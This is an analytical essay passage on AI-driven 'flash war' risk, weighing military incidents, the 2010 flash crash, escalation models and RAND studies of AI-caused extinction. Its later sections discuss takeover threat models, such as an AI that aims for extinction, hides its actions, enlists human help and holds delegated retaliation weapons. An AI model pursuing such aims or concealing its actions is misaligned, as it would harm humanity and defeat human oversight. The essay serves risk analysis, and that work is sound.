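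One American missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Early suspicion fell on AI, but Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Sources told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Inquiries then focused on whether a person had verified the target, and Air Force Times found that officials had still not answered that question.

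People can be to blame for the old data and still have relied too much on the software that processed it. Human responsibility for the target did not stop the strike. The war gives less support to the idea that machines take over political decisions, because people started it and used AI to fight it faster. Singer points out that nobody has linked the decision to attack Iran to the fears about AI that dominate research on nuclear risk.

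At about the same time, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Desmarais (2026) reported in *AI on the battlefield* that Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI. President Trump said the government would stop using Anthropic's tools. Within hours, US forces used them in the attack on Iran, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

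The dispute was partly about whether a supplier or the government should set the limits, so it does not prove that the Pentagon planned to remove people from decisions to fire. But it suggests that a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard when the customer can use another supplier. Even a president's decision to drop a system may take time to affect operations that already depend on it.

Russia may have gone further in automating individual attacks. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with an onboard computer. The claim comes from Russia's opponent in the war, and it is hard to tell from wreckage how much of a drone's targeting was automated in flight. If the description is accurate, a machine now makes a choice that people almost always used to make. But Russia's leaders had started the war years earlier,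 and selecting a vehicle to attack on an existing front is not a decision to widen the war.

### The Chinese ship

A near miss in the spring of 2026 came closer to the higher level. An intelligence report circulated through the US military, falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report "immediately set off alarm bells", Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

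In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) traces how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had AI write up the result in the usual format for such reports, which apparently made the claim look like ordinary analysis.

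Officials caught the error when they examined the underlying intelligence. By then, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air. According to Slashdot's extract from the CNN story, officials discovered the error "only just before the planned operation". Neither Schuler nor Slashdot says how many hours passed between the report and its correction. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying.

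One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that claim is harder to establish than the error. China might have responded to a boarding with a protest, as governments often do after incidents at sea. Any fighting that followed would have been inadvertent escalation, because American commanders would have deliberately boarded the ship because of a false belief.

The incident supports both sides of the argument about human control. People made every decision to act and stopped the operation. But the check came very late, and the officials who received the report may not have known to be suspicious of it. The analyst had trusted a machine's output, which later readers trusted because it looked like a colleague's work. A rule requiring a human in the loop would have made no difference, since there were already several. A requirement to label AI-generated claims and trace them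 to their sources might have exposed the error sooner. According to Schuler, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying such information.

Events in the near miss moved slowly enough for someone to look again, so it was not a small-scale flash war. If software had been authorised to act on the report, that last check would not have happened.

### The Petrov case

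In the best-known example of a person overruling a machine, Petrov dismissed a Soviet system's missile warning in September 1983. In the CAIS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues write that Soviet protocol was to treat such a warning as a genuine attack, and that a nuclear counterstrike would probably have followed if Petrov had passed it on. Horowitz also believes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine.

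Others doubt that so much depended on Petrov. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither superpower would have considered a nuclear launch on the evidence of a single system, and that ground radars and other sources would have had to confirm the satellite warning. The Russian government has an interest in making its nuclear command look safe, but Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has also questioned whether his report would have led to a launch. Petrov's superiors could have waited for the radars, which would have found no missiles.

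On this account, an AI in Petrov's place would have sent a false warning to people who could still reject it. Nuclear war would have followed only if those people had also trusted the warning, or if a system had removed them from the process. The incident is therefore weaker evidence that replacing one officer would have caused a catastrophe. It is still good evidence that warning systems can produce convincing false alarms, and a false report confirmed by the duty officer would have reached Soviet leaders at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War.

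Petrov later said that an attack with only a handful of missiles made little sense to him, and that he did not fully trust the new warning system. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust can help protect against automation bias in detecting missile attacks. A future officer whose system has been right for many years will distrust it less, and may find it much harder to report a malfunction.

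## Whether a stock market crash is evidence for an AI catastrophe

People who warn of a flash war cite the flash crash, in which a stock market collapsed at machine speed, because no war has ever escalated that fast. They argue that automated weapons might turn one false alarm into a general exchange of fire, much as trading programs spread a fall in prices. They then infer that this exchange would lead to mass death, or even extinction. The flash crash is some evidence that automated forces could escalate quickly, but it is almost no evidence of how many people would die.

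### What happened on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders were already nervous, which *Crash Cart* (Chilton 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the US futures regulator (the CFTC), blamed on bad economic news from Europe. It added that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

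This rule was dangerous because heavy trading doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. If traders merely pass contracts among themselves, volume rises, and a program like this one sells faster into a market with no new buyers.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account of the next 13 minutes. The program sold about 35,000 contracts. Fast traders bought some of them at first, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's number.

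At that moment the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through until the market reopened with an auction. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had recovered almost all its losses. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing supports it. Many individual shares kept falling, though, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from the shares' starting prices.

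Kirilenko and colleagues also examined the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts, 16 of which they classed as high-frequency traders. These 16 had generated about a third of trading volume over the previous three days, and their trading pattern did not change significantly as prices fell. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, as prices dropped further, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier.

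In the flash crash, people decided to sell an enormous number of contracts, a crude program carried out the order, and the fast traders behaved much as they did on other days. This supports Scharre's warning that systems can cause a disaster together while each works as designed. It gives less support to the CAIS story, in which a single mistaken detection is enough to start a war, because the order behind the crash produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year and came on a day that was already bad for the market.

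### From traders to armies

Every E-mini trade went through one exchange, so a sale immediately changed the price that all other traders saw, and their programs could respond within milliseconds. Rival militaries are much less closely connected. Each watches the other through its own sensors, follows secret rules, and uses weapons that usually take time to arrive. A false radar track in one country has no effect on the other country's computers until a person or program acts on it.

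Separate systems can still become coupled if someone has a reason to connect them. Shares and futures trade in different places, but Chilton notes that arbitrageurs spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. Militaries also have a reason, because they watch an enemy's launchers so they can react to them. As they automate more of that reaction, their forces become more like two linked markets.

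Markets also have a source of stability that weapons lack, because a falling price gives traders a reason to buy. This helps explain why the E-mini recovered in under half an hour. The losses of a war may persuade governments to stop, but they don't change the behavior of a program with a fixed rule for returning fire. An exchange can also cancel some trades after an obvious error, whereas the sinking of a ship is irreversible.

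An invented example helps to separate the question of whether an exchange of fire grows from the question of how fast it moves. Suppose each automated attack triggers *g* further attacks on average. A false alarm causes one attack, which leads to *g* more, then *g*², and so on. If *g* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*).

That comes to 2 attacks when *g* is 0.5 and 10 when *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the exchange could continue until the weapons run out or someone stops it.

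The speed of escalation also depends on how long each response takes. Two programs that respond to each other every 10 milliseconds could go through 30,000 cycles in five minutes. If each response had to wait for a 20-minute missile flight, they would not complete one cycle in that time. With *g* at 1.1, a first attack and 50 rounds of responses would add up to almost 1,300 attacks. This would take half a second on the fast cycle and nearly 17 hours on the slow one.

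Speed matters because it determines whether people have time to intervene and bring *g* down, but it does not change *g* by itself. Two very fast systems with cautious rules would stop after a few shots. The flash crash shows that automated reactions can feed on one another for several minutes, but it cannot be used to estimate *g* for the air defences or cyber programs of two rival states, because that value depends on rules the states keep secret. The example also oversimplifies by treating all attacks as alike, when a network intrusion and a missile strike would provoke very different responses.

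### Weapon speed and decision speed

Faster decisions help a military most when decision-making is its main source of delay. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, a defender that chooses its response in one second gains little over one that takes ten minutes, and gives up the chance to check the warning against another sensor. We should therefore expect flash wars mainly where weapons act faster than people can deliberate, such as in cyberspace, among drones at close range, or between lasers. This fits Scharre's view that cyberspace is the most likely setting.

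But a long flight time slows the cycle only if each side waits for the missile to land, as the example assumes. Automated launch on warning would cut the cycle to the time the sensors need, which is a few minutes or less. Both sides could then have nuclear missiles in the air, with no way to recall them, before the first one landed. So missile flight times are reassuring if governments keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but much less so if a government automates them.

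A fast cyber exchange could also lead to a slower and far more dangerous crisis. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) share the worry of Horowitz and colleagues that a government could mistake a cyberattack for an attack on its nuclear command. They discuss it in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, which is a general survey rather than a critique of the flash war. Two cyber programs might fight for a few seconds, and the leaders of one country would then have perhaps an hour to decide whether a nuclear strike was coming. People would make the nuclear decision, but they would be acting on a false belief caused by the cyber exchange.

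The way the market's pause worked also strengthens Scharre's point that war has no referee. The exchange had programmed the pause in advance, so no official had to notice the crash and trigger it. A country could likewise program its weapons to stop after a certain number of shots. But the exchange stopped every trader at once, so nobody lost by waiting, whereas a country that paused alone during a real attack would leave the enemy free to keep firing.

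It would also be harder to work out what had happened in a flash war. Regulators could demand records from all the traders after the 2010 crash, but they did not release their final findings until 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). A government in a flash war would have only its own records and its guesses about the enemy's.

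### From an exchange of fire to mass death

A flash war would become a catastrophe only if the fighting escalated to weapons that can kill on a huge scale, someone or something decided to use them, and attempts to stop the war failed. The flash crash is not evidence about how likely these steps are, because the worst a trading program can do is lose money.

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. They doubt that autonomous weapons alone will soon cause one. One estimate they discuss puts the cost of killing 100,000 people with small drones at $40 million, assuming that each drone costs $100, half of them fail, and delivery doubles the price. That is close to the $48.5 million cost of a Minuteman III missile with three warheads, so drones would not be an obviously cheaper way to kill on that scale.

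Their argument about production is outdated. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade, but Ukraine has since built millions of drones in a single year. Even with enough drones, an accidental exchange between two armed forces would have to turn into a sustained attack on civilians to kill a million people, and most military drones are built to attack soldiers and equipment.

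This difficulty does not arise with nuclear war. Maas and colleagues report that the 1962 American war plan would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries. Even 100 bombs dropped on cities might produce enough smoke to cut Chinese and American maize and wheat harvests by 20 to 40 percent for five years, which would put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the climate models behind such estimates, but a large nuclear war would be a catastrophe even without any effect on the climate.

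The survey describes six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely. Horowitz also raises three of them: rushed leaders, cyberattacks on nuclear command networks, and fear for a country's second-strike capability. AI could also mislead leaders with false information, or fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as electricity grids. All five could contribute to a nuclear war that people order. Only the sixth, letting AI authorise launches or choose targets, would remove people from the decision, and few states seem interested in that. So a flash war would most plausibly lead to mass death through frightened or misinformed leaders, and the CAIS story, in which machines do everything, is less likely.

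### From catastrophe to extinction

Extinction would require much more. A team at RAND tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone, starting from the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively do it. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarised the results in his 2025 Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

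The team did find two plausible routes to extinction, through engineered pathogens and through industrial gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide. But Vermeer writes that "none of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident". The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get help from humans, hide its actions, and keep operating after society had collapsed. The machines in the CAIS story control weapons but meet none of the other requirements. They retaliate because of an error, and nothing in the story suggests that they would hunt down the survivors.

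In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI that had taken control from humanity could take as long as it liked to carry out its plans. That may be a good answer to RAND, but it concerns an AI with lasting power and a purpose, so it gives no reason to think an accidental war is more likely to end in extinction.

A better defence of the existential claim is that outcomes other than extinction can also be existential. RAND deliberately excluded the collapse of society. Maas and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether humanity would recover from a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation. Some analysts expect humanity to survive even if more than 99.99 percent of people died. Others think such a war could lead to a slow extinction or permanently worsen the survivors' prospects. A flash war could therefore be an existential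 risk, but only if it became a very large nuclear war and humanity then failed to recover.

### What a story can and cannot support

The CAIS story shows how a flash war might unfold, but it doesn't show that one is likely, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that it does. Readers can easily forget this because added details make a story more vivid, even though each one makes it less probable. RAND researchers considered several ways AI might cause a major war and concluded in November 2025 that none was likely to trigger one directly. They reasoned that leaders usually try to manage crises and that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression.

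Another objection is that a flash war does not require advanced AI. The program that sold 75,000 E-minis followed a very simple rule, and a simple rule for returning fire could also start a flash war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* separates wars that people wage with AI from takeovers by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. A flash war fits neither description well, since its machines may follow their instructions exactly. It gives reason to worry about hasty automation but is not evidence that AI systems will develop dangerous goals.

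Advanced AI still matters to the scenario because militaries are more likely to delegate decisions to systems that seem to have good judgement. If they delegate retaliation, a misaligned system would not have to seize weapons, because it would already have one of the four things on RAND's list. This is a better reason to connect the flash war with misalignment than the crash, which involved neither advanced AI nor unintended goals.

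Those who take the scenario seriously can also answer that it could matter even if it is unlikely. If the chance of a flash war between nuclear powers were 1 percent a year, one in 20 such wars led to the use of nuclear weapons, and half of those became a general nuclear war, the annual chance of a general nuclear war from this cause would be 1 in 4,000. If such a war killed 285 million people, the expected toll would be about 71,000 deaths a year.

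These probabilities are invented, and the flash crash could inform only the first of them, and only weakly. Yet even if the result were ten times too high, the corrected figure would be about 7,000 deaths a year. That would justify considerable effort to keep automated cyber weapons away from nuclear networks, or to limit how many times a weapon can fire before a person must approve more. It would not justify every precaution, since a slower defence also leads to more deaths when an attack is real.
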